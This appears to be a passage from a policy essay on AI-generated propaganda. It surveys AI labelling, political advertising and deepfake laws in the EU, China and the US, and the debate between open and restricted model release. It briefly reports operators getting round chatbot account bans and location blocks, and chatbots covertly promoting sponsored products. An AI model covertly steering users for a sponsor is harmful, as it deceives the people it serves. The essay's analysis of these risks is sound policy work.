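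Article 50 also requires disclosure of AI use, but not of who is paying for it. Shoppers may know they are using a chatbot without knowing that it is promoting sponsored products. People who post deepfakes in a purely personal capacity are exempt, but someone who regularly earns money from them is not.

### China's labelling rules

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 1, 2025, cover more of the steps between a model and its audience. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued them in March 2025, together with a mandatory national standard. The rules require visible or audible labels on content that could confuse or mislead the public. They also require hidden labels in the file's metadata that give the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content.

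Social media platforms must check uploads for these hidden labels. If a platform finds one, it must tell users that the content is AI-generated. If it finds none but the user who posted the content declares it as AI-generated, the platform must mark it as possibly AI-generated. If there is no label or declaration but the platform detects other signs of AI, it must mark the content as suspected to be AI-generated. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

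Giving platforms this job makes sense, because a file often loses its metadata when someone takes a screenshot or converts it to another format. But the system could help the authorities trace critics. For example, a user may ask a provider for content without a visible label, but the provider must then keep records of the request for at least six months. An AI label also wouldn't show readers when an article followed a government script.

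### Political advertising in the EU

The EU regulates political advertising through Regulation 2024/900, most of which has applied since October 10, 2025. Each advertisement must carry a label and identify its sponsor, the election or law it concerns, and any targeting. A linked notice must give further details, including the amount paid and any use of AI in the targeting. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy advertisements about an election in the three months before it.

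The regulation also allows campaigns to target online political advertisements only with data collected from the person concerned, and only with that person's explicit consent. They may not profile people using special categories of data, such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions, or target anyone at least a year below the voting age. A campaign in the EU therefore couldn't legally guess people's politics from their Reddit posts and aim advertisements at them, or target voters by race and religion as the Malaysian platform was designed to do.

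Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU, and Meta did the same in July 2025. Both objected to the legal uncertainty. The EU's definition of political advertising covers messages meant to influence legislation as well as elections, so a charity's advertisement about a climate law could count. Google said it could not reliably identify such advertisements at scale and lacked dependable data on local elections. Meta called the requirements unworkable. A company could be fined up to 6% of its annual turnover for a mistake, while political advertisements bring in only a small part of either company's revenue.

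Google's and Meta's withdrawal hurts honest campaigns. In *Online Political Microtargeting*, a 2018 law review article, Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues argued that targeted advertising could help small parties that can't afford television and reach people who ignore the news. A farmers' party, for example, could save money by advertising only in rural areas. They also warned that a party could mislead voters by presenting itself to each of them as a one-issue party. The regulation was meant to reduce this danger while keeping the benefits, but on Google's and Meta's services it removed both. Covert operators lost much less, because they can use fake accounts and invented newsrooms without buying labelled advertisements.

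### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The day after the proposal, the Parliament and the member states' governments had not yet taken positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The new rules would apply 12 months after the act entered into force, so they cannot affect shopping chatbots before late 2027.

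Its Article 10 would ban traders from designing or running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Existing EU law has a similar rule for online platforms, but this one would cover every trader. A chatbot would probably count as an interface. Unlike Article 5 of the AI Act, the ban would not require significant harm, so it would fit the covert bookshop much better. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for widespread infringements.

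The proposal's limits on personal data are weaker. It would ban advertising based on special categories of data, such as health or religion, and advertising based on profiling when the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor. An earlier plan would also have banned personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities more generally, but the published proposal does not. Article 12, the provision on targeted advertising, would give little protection to a person who told a chatbot about losing a job, because unemployment is not a special category.

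Under the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act, personalised prices would be illegal only if they were reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader was reasonably certain that the customer was a minor or vulnerable. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal protects people well enough from personalised prices and AI agents.

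### The robocall that imitated President Biden

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state received a recorded phone call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. It told Democrats to save their votes for the general election in November, although they could vote in both elections. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

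Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software. Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's opponents, whose campaign denied knowing about the calls. Kramer said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI.

| Proceeding | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Kramer | $6 million fine, September 2024 |
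| FCC | Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls | $1 million settlement, August 2024 |
| New Hampshire criminal trial | Kramer | Acquitted of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, June 2025 |

The FCC fined Kramer under an existing law against displaying a false caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm, so it did not need a law on deepfakes or proof that the calls had stopped anyone from voting. The criminal case was harder, and Kramer was acquitted. His lawyers argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a candidate, because his name was not on the ballot. After the acquittal, Kramer said he would not pay the FCC's fine. The settlement with Lingo may therefore do more to prevent similar calls, since it also required the company to check its customers and their caller ID information more carefully.

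The FCC ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use them. The ruling covers phone calls but not a cloned voice in an online video.

### Deepfake laws and the free-speech objection

By late 2025, 28 American states had passed laws on deepfakes in elections. Texas passed the first in 2019, making it a crime to create and distribute a deceptive video within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. Many later laws allow such material if it carries a label.

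California went further with two laws in 2024. One let candidates, officials and others sue people who distributed materially deceptive election content. The other required large platforms to remove or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both laws in court. X and the satirical website The Babylon Bee also sued.

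In August 2025, federal judge John Mendez struck down both laws. He found that the rule for platforms conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what users post, and that the other law violated the First Amendment, which protects much false political speech. The second law allowed parody only with a label in text as large as the largest text in the video, and Kohls's label would have filled the screen.

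The strongest argument for such laws is that a candidate has no time to answer a fake recording that spreads the night before a vote, so the remedy courts usually prefer, answering false speech with true speech, would not work. The risk is that politicians will use the laws against satire and criticism, and even a weak lawsuit can be expensive to defend against. A narrow law against lying about when, where or how to vote would avoid most of this danger. It could cover the harmful part of the New Hampshire call, whether the voice was real or cloned, without restricting Kohls's parody.

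### Personalised prices and federal pressure on the states

Commercial disclosure rules are more likely to survive in American courts. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on November 10, 2025. A business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Each violation can cost up to $1,000. The law exempts insurers and many financial companies, and lets ride-hailing firms use a passenger's location to calculate a fare without displaying the notice.

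The National Retail Federation argued that the notice was misleading and violated retailers' freedom of speech. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October 2025, because governments can more easily require plain factual statements in commerce than restrict political speech. The notice does not tell customers whether they are paying more than others, or which data the shop used. It would not appear in the FTC's example of the baby thermometers.

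The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. Under the order, states with laws the administration considered onerous could also lose some broadband funding.

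The order asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when a state law that makes a company alter truthful AI output conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive practices. A single national standard would be simpler for companies than 50 state ones. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and when Trump signed this one, Congress had not passed a general law on election deepfakes to replace the states' laws.

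### Do labels reduce persuasion?

Labels are easier to enforce than a ban on harmful manipulation, because an inspector can see whether a message has a label. But they may do less to change what people believe. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford University tested this in 2025 by showing 1,601 Americans AI-generated messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages shifted support by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's views moved.

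This is reasonable behaviour if the argument is sound, since a good reason to support a policy is still good when a machine writes it. A label naming a hidden sponsor is more useful, because readers can see why the writer might be leaving something out. But labelling the sponsored books in the bookshop experiment had no clear effect on what people chose.

Labels can also mislead readers about content that has none. In experiments that Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and colleagues published in 2020, putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. If honest companies label their AI-generated content and propagandists do not, readers may trust the propaganda more. Machine-readable marks avoid some of this problem because platforms and researchers can use them to find related posts without relying on readers.

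Limiting campaigns' access to personal data may not make their messages much less persuasive, since such data added little to persuasion in the Levers study. The limits do more to protect privacy, and they make it harder for campaigns to choose whom to contact or to find people in financial trouble.

A ban on manipulation addresses the harm most directly but requires the most evidence. An authority could collect much of it by testing a company's chatbot against a version without the hidden instructions, as Salvi and colleagues did. For shopping, a ban that applies even when the harm isn't significant, enforced through such tests, looks more promising than another label. In politics, the same power would let officials decide which arguments had impaired voters' judgement, so requiring campaigns to name their sponsors is safer, even if it changes fewer minds.

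### Enforcement against foreign states

The AI Act covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. But a European regulator can't easily collect a fine from a Russian intelligence service or question its contractors. Investigators also often can't identify the client behind an influence firm, so a court can't punish that client.

Governments can impose sanctions instead. In December 2025, the EU sanctioned John Mark Dougan, the American propagandist in Moscow who had talked about changing "worldwide AI". Sanctions can freeze his assets in the EU and keep him from travelling there, but he can still publish from Russia.

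The law has more power over the companies that foreign operators depend on, such as chatbot providers, web hosts, social media platforms and phone carriers, than over the operators themselves. The European Commission expects providers to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation and to forbid it in their terms of use. Articles 5 and 50 of the AI Act apply even to systems released under free and open-source licences, many of which are exempt from its other rules. But an operator who runs such a model privately can remove the software that marks its output. Unless they require licences to develop models, regulators then have to look for the operation where it reaches its audience, on a platform or in a newsroom.

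## The argument over broad access and restricted release

Governments can also act earlier, when a company builds a model or decides who may use it. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, proposed safety standards and possibly licences for the most capable models. Jeremy Howard, who had been unsure whether OpenAI should release GPT-2, opposed the plan that same month in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Both sides treated propaganda as one of several dangers, including weapons and hacking. Parts of each argument are weaker when applied to propaganda.

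### The proposal for licences

Anderljung and colleagues were concerned with general-purpose models that could seriously threaten public safety. One example was a model that could, with little instruction, produce and spread highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each person. They did not think the models of 2023 were yet this dangerous.

They gave three reasons why such models would be hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes only after release, when users find better prompts or connect the model to new tools. Determined users can get around safeguards. Models also spread, because developers publish weights, thieves may steal them, and rivals often match a new result within one or two years. One of their examples of spread was StyleGAN, a program that generates realistic faces. Nvidia released it in February 2019, and investigators found its faces on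 fake social media profiles later that year.

Under the proposal, developers would test a model for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine it, base the release decision on the results and monitor it for problems after release. Regulators would learn about new models through mandatory reports, audits and protected whistleblowers. Companies that broke the rules could be fined. Developers of the riskiest models might need a licence before a wide release, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a medicine, and perhaps another licence before development.

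Anderljung and colleagues warned that requiring licences for the models of 2023 could be too burdensome and could strengthen established companies. They also said open release could be "an important public good". But they thought open models should exclude potentially dangerous abilities until developers could show that safe deployment was feasible. They compared this to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the company has had time to fix it.

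### Howard's reply

Howard argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never cause harm, because people can use it for almost anything, like a computer or a pen. If the law demands such a guarantee, a developer can comply only by keeping the model to itself and letting the public use it through a narrow, controlled service. A model with open weights could never meet that demand, because anyone can retrain it.

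The people inside the company would still have the full model. They could retrain it, study its internal workings and use it to build the next one, so their lead would grow. Everyone else who wanted power or money would try to get the full model. Governments and large companies could train their own, which he thought would cost about $100 million. Others could get a copy through theft, bribery or blackmail, since a model is only a file of numbers. He argued that a government could prevent all this only by monitoring everyone's computers, because people could train a model together on ordinary gaming hardware.

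Society would then divide into "haves" and "have-nots". The haves, including big companies, governments and organised criminals, could use their models for mass propaganda or to monopolise the most profitable industries. A company whose model handled most of what people read and wrote could shape their beliefs and censor whatever it liked. Howard argued that differences in power this large have historically led to violence and subjugation.

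He therefore wanted governments to leave development open and regulate use. Someone who did harm with a model would be liable, but its developer generally would not be unless it had been negligent. He also supported special rules for high-risk applications and mandatory disclosure when somebody connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

Howard made this argument for a future in which AI becomes extremely powerful. He thought the proposed rules would be unnecessary but tolerable if progress stalled. He also thought society had time to wait, citing a forecast of a less than 1% chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043. Progress since then makes that figure look far too low, which weakens his case for waiting but makes his warning about concentrated power more relevant.

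### What insiders gain

Howard is right that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model against misuse, and propaganda is an especially clear case. Anderljung and colleagues made a similar point about copywriting, which can help a company write to its staff or a propagandist write disinformation. But they asked developers to match safeguards to the risk, not to guarantee against misuse, and a safeguard can be useful even if it sometimes fails. The Bangladeshi operator who rotated through 29 Claude accounts got around Anthropic's controls, but would not have needed any accounts to run an open model.

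Full access to a model also seems to matter less for persuasion than Howard's argument implies. In the Levers study, instructing a model to use facts and evidence increased persuasion about as much as using a specially trained reward model to choose an open model's replies. Any chatbot customer can give that instruction.

A chatbot owner's main advantage is its audience. By changing Grok's system prompt, xAI changed what a widely used chatbot told people, without needing a better model. This supports Howard's fear of companies controlling what people read. Open weights only partly address that fear, because most people will probably keep using the popular chatbot even if they can download another, and published weights do not reveal the system prompt a company uses in its own service.

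Open weights give businesses and researchers an alternative to closed models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that open weights let more people decide what a model may say, whereas the developer of a closed model decides alone. Open weights also make some research on propaganda easier. Waight and colleagues could train copies of Llama 2 on Chinese state media and compare them because Meta had published the weights.

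The same applies to market dominance. A shop can build its own assistant on an open model instead of depending on OpenAI or Google. This helps the shop compete, but its customers may be no better off, because the shop can write a system prompt that promotes whatever it wants to sell. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration among the companies that supply computing power and chips.

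### Recalling and monitoring open weights

A developer cannot take back published weights, and even a limited release can become an open one. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites.

Whether anyone can monitor an open model depends on where it runs. By default, the developer cannot see how the model is used, even if the operator runs it on rented cloud computers. But some hosting companies know which models they are running, as Amazon does with its Bedrock service, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. Careful operators would avoid these services, so the monitoring might catch only careless ones.

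In countering influence operations, this loss of visibility may be the most serious drawback of open weights, because investigators would have only an operation's posts, websites and accounts as evidence.

### States that train their own models

Restricted release does little to stop a government that can train its own model. Howard's $100 million is a small sum for most states, and a useful model can cost much less. Kapoor and colleagues calculated that Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of processor time, or about $6 million at early 2024 prices. The estimate excludes salaries and failed experiments. But a propaganda office does not need the best model, because GPT-3's articles were already nearly as persuasive as real propaganda.

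The Chinese operation against Japan's prime minister ran Chinese models on its own computers, and apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it. Restrictions may inconvenience other states more. Iranian and Russian operators evaded American companies' location blocks, which suggests they found ChatGPT and Claude better or more convenient than the alternatives.

Small operators can't train a model, but they can download one that is already public. New restrictions would therefore reduce propaganda only if future models could do something important that existing open models can't.

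### Propaganda and software flaws

Howard argued that wide access makes society safer because most people will use models to create and protect. He pointed to open-source software such as Linux, and to the benefits of letting many experts look for threats. This can work very well in software. Someone finds a flaw, the maintainers fix it, and everyone who installs the fix is protected from that flaw.

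Propaganda has no equivalent fix. A journalist who disproves a story about President Zelenskyy's yachts does not protect readers from the next invented story, and many people who saw the original will never see the correction. Wikipedia, another of Howard's examples, is a closer comparison because its volunteers deal with false claims. But they can correct an article for every later reader, which nobody can do for a rumour on Telegram.

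This difference also weakens the comparison Anderljung and colleagues drew with software flaws. Keeping a flaw secret makes sense because the company is working on a fix. Holding back a model gives people time to build detectors and warn the public, but these offer only partial protection, as OpenAI found with its detector for GPT-2.

Models can still help people resist propaganda. Conversations with chatbots have reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and some researchers at the Carnegie Endowment expect generative AI to help those who combat disinformation, according to NTIA's *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, part of a 2024 US government report. But a hosted chatbot is enough for much of this work, so the best argument for open weights in this area is that they make people less dependent on providers. They matter most to people who cannot use a hosted chatbot safely, such as an Iranian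 journalist in a country that Anthropic blocks, or a human rights group that doesn't want to send witnesses' messages to a foreign company.

### Measuring marginal risk

To make this debate more precise, Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models compared with closed models or older technology. The table applies these steps to influence operations.

| Step | Applied to influence operations |
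|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A state office or hired firm privately runs an open model to write posts, articles and fake profiles |
| Describe the existing risk | Human writers and hosted chatbots already produce this material |
| Describe the existing defences | Providers close accounts, social networks remove fake profiles, and editors check contributors |
| Look for evidence of marginal risk | Open models avoid refusals and providers' logs, but do not supply an audience |
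| Consider new defences | Social networks can look for coordinated accounts whichever model wrote the posts |
| State the uncertainties | Private use is hard to count, and future models may get better at distribution |

How much an open model saves an influence operation depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose an operation costs $100,000, including $20,000 for human writers. If a hosted chatbot would cut the writing cost to $3,000 and an open model would cut it to $2,000, the open model saves $18,000 compared with human writers but only $1,000 compared with the chatbot. Even if the writing were free, the operation would save only a fifth of its budget.

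Kapoor and colleagues used their framework to review seven studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The one on disinformation, by Micah Musser, showed that models could make propaganda cheaper to write. But it did not examine whether the additional propaganda would work, and it left out the costs of maintaining accounts and avoiding moderation. Kapoor and colleagues thought these distribution costs would probably exceed the cost of writing.

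The framework sometimes weighs against open release. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to sexual images made without people's consent, they found that open models added considerable risk. Creating such an image is much of the harm, and an abuser can hurt the victim by sending it to a few acquaintances, whereas a propagandist usually needs a much larger audience.

In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues called distribution the key bottleneck for influence operations. They argued that policymakers should focus on the online platforms that control how far content spreads. They also knew of no empirical evidence that open models had made society more vulnerable to disinformation. Later cases mostly support their argument, since LKM's thousands of articles drew little visible engagement, while Radio Lengo Songo already had listeners.

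Some operations, such as sending false letters to legislators or false comments to regulators, don't need a large audience, so making text easier to write removes more of the difficulty than it does for operations that must reach many people. But checking that the sender is real works whether the model is open or closed.

Models might also begin to distribute propaganda. Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a future model could spread disinformation by itself through trusted channels such as traditional media. The operators of Bogus Bylines have already used ChatGPT to draft emails pitching articles to editors. If a model could invent a journalist, find suitable outlets, negotiate with editors and learn from each rejection, all with little human help, distribution would become much cheaper too. Publishing the weights of such a model would add far more risk than publishing those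 of another model that only writes well.

The framework has a practical weakness here, because a lack of evidence about private use offers little reassurance. Judging releases one at a time is also risky, because each new open model may add little to the one before even if ten releases together add a lot. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not weigh risks against benefits or cover unanticipated dangers, so it can only inform a decision to release a model.

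### The NTIA's recommendation

In a July 30, 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor open models for risks but not restrict those then available (NTIA, 2024).

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compares restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency chose monitoring because it had too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. Under this plan, the government would choose warning signs for each risk, set thresholds in advance and consider acting when a threshold was crossed. The agency admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity for this for many risks. It also noted that restrictions would work much better if other countries adopted similar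 ones.

The NTIA found mixed assessments of how open models affect disinformation. They could let more people produce propaganda, but researchers disagreed about whether this mattered when distribution was the harder problem. The NTIA's examples of AI in elections do not make a strong case for restricting open weights. Campaigners for Prime Minister Narendra Modi and other Indian politicians used open models to make videos that addressed voters by name. Some accounts after the election said that the feared confusion had not occurred, and that AI had helped politicians reach voters in India's 22 official languages. The fake Biden call in New Hampshire, by contrast, was made with a proprietary voice model.

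The NTIA's approach is reasonable for propaganda, because current open models seem to add little to its reach. But the approach depends on the government watching for changes. A useful threshold would be passing a test in which a model must, without human help, place invented stories with consenting editors or build a following on a simulated social network.

### American policy in 2026

By 2026, the US government was intervening much more directly, mainly in the release of closed models. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

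President Trump also signed an executive order on AI security that month. It lets the government access certain models in the 30 days before their release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration did not approve private companies' releases.

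In August, officials presented companies with a framework for testing models before release. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework asks developers to submit closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, but exempts open-weight models from American companies. Submission is voluntary, but industry executives thought refusing would be risky. Xinhua reported that an exempt open model might face review later if its abilities increased sharply.

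The government had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not be sure which models it covered. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system. Like the 2023 proposal, the system gives the government a role before release, but it lacks published standards that outsiders could criticise.

The exemption also reverses the priorities of Anderljung and colleagues. If testers miss a danger, a provider can switch off a closed model within hours, but a developer cannot take back an open one. The exemption makes some sense while open models are less capable than closed ones, because the government can use tests of the leading closed models to anticipate what open ones will be able to do later. But if open models advanced suddenly, a review after release would come too late to keep the weights out of circulation.

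Businesses that rely on cheap open models have good reason to defend the exemption. On December 2, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, saying that many industries benefited from their lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### How much time a restriction buys

The NTIA uses the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Restrictions on open weights are most useful during this period, because an open model with the ability may be impossible to remove from circulation. In July 2023, Howard judged the best open models to be about as good as companies' cheaper, second-tier models. In late 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Holding back a leading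 model may therefore delay wide access to its abilities by only months.

That delay is of little use against ordinary propaganda, because open models have been able to write it well enough for years. A delay would be more useful for a new ability, such as running a whole campaign without supervision, because social networks and news editors could use the time to test their defences against the closed model.

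### Restrictions for hacking and for influence

The best-known restricted releases of 2026 responded to the danger of hacking. Anthropic initially gave its Mythos model to a few partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI set up a similar programme, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. The August framework also uses hacking ability to decide which models to test. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, but CNBC's account does not link that request to propaganda.

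GPT-2 remains the clearest example of a company withholding a language model largely because it feared propaganda. Companies don't have to explain every decision, so one may have delayed or limited a model because of concerns about influence without saying so. Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation could also lead it to restrict a model in future.

The focus on hacking is easier to justify because a model that finds a flaw in widely used software can cause damage immediately, and early access lets defenders fix the flaw first. Defenders would have much less to fix if they were given early access to a persuasive model.

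### Options between open and closed

Bommasani and colleagues describe a range of choices for developers, from keeping a model for their own use, to offering it through a chatbot or a service that lets customers retrain it, to publishing its weights, alone or with the training data and code.

Staged release widens access gradually. It is useful if researchers can learn something at each stage that could change the next decision. This is difficult with influence operations, which may take months to discover. A developer could learn more by running persuasion experiments at each stage than by waiting to discover covert operations.

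Vetted access limits a model to approved users. For hacking tools, a developer can start with companies that maintain important software. Such a list is much harder to draw up for a model that writes and persuades, because almost every organisation has a legitimate use for one. LKM was an advertising agency and might have passed a basic check. Verifying customers' identities would still make it harder for a banned firm to return under another name, and the checks could be limited to customers who generate very large volumes of text. The shutdown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 shows how disruptive an identity requirement can be if a provider cannot meet it.

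Researcher access would help answer questions about influence that companies have little reason to investigate. The NTIA recommended giving independent researchers access to some closed models, partly to study how AI affects people's behaviour and the information they receive. They could test whether an update had made a chatbot more persuasive or more favourable to its owner. They would also need stable access to old versions, because nobody can repeat an experiment on a model once the company has retired it. Open weights largely solve this problem, since a researcher can keep a copy.

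Audits can reveal more because the auditor can demand records. An auditor could compare a provider's system prompts with the published ones, check whether advertisers influence answers, and measure persuasion before a release. This would address much of Howard's concern about powerful companies without requiring them to publish their weights. The NTIA wanted the government to encourage audits and, where appropriate, to require them for certain closed models. An audit of an open model would have to include attempts to remove its safeguards and retrain it for propaganda, because auditors can't know what a stranger will do with the weights.

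Howard prefers to hold users liable for what they do with a model, which works well when the user is a known company. A court can punish a retailer for a deceptive shopping assistant, but it usually can't reach a Russian contractor. Some lawmakers have therefore considered making developers liable for what others do with their models. Bommasani and colleagues object that this would burden open developers most, because anyone can modify their models and the developers can't supervise the results.

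A fairer rule would tie responsibility to control. A provider writes the system prompt, sees the requests and can close accounts, so it can reasonably be held responsible for any hidden instructions it adds and for ignoring obvious abuse. The developer of an open model controls only what it publishes and when, so it should have to test the model before release, including its ability to find an audience.
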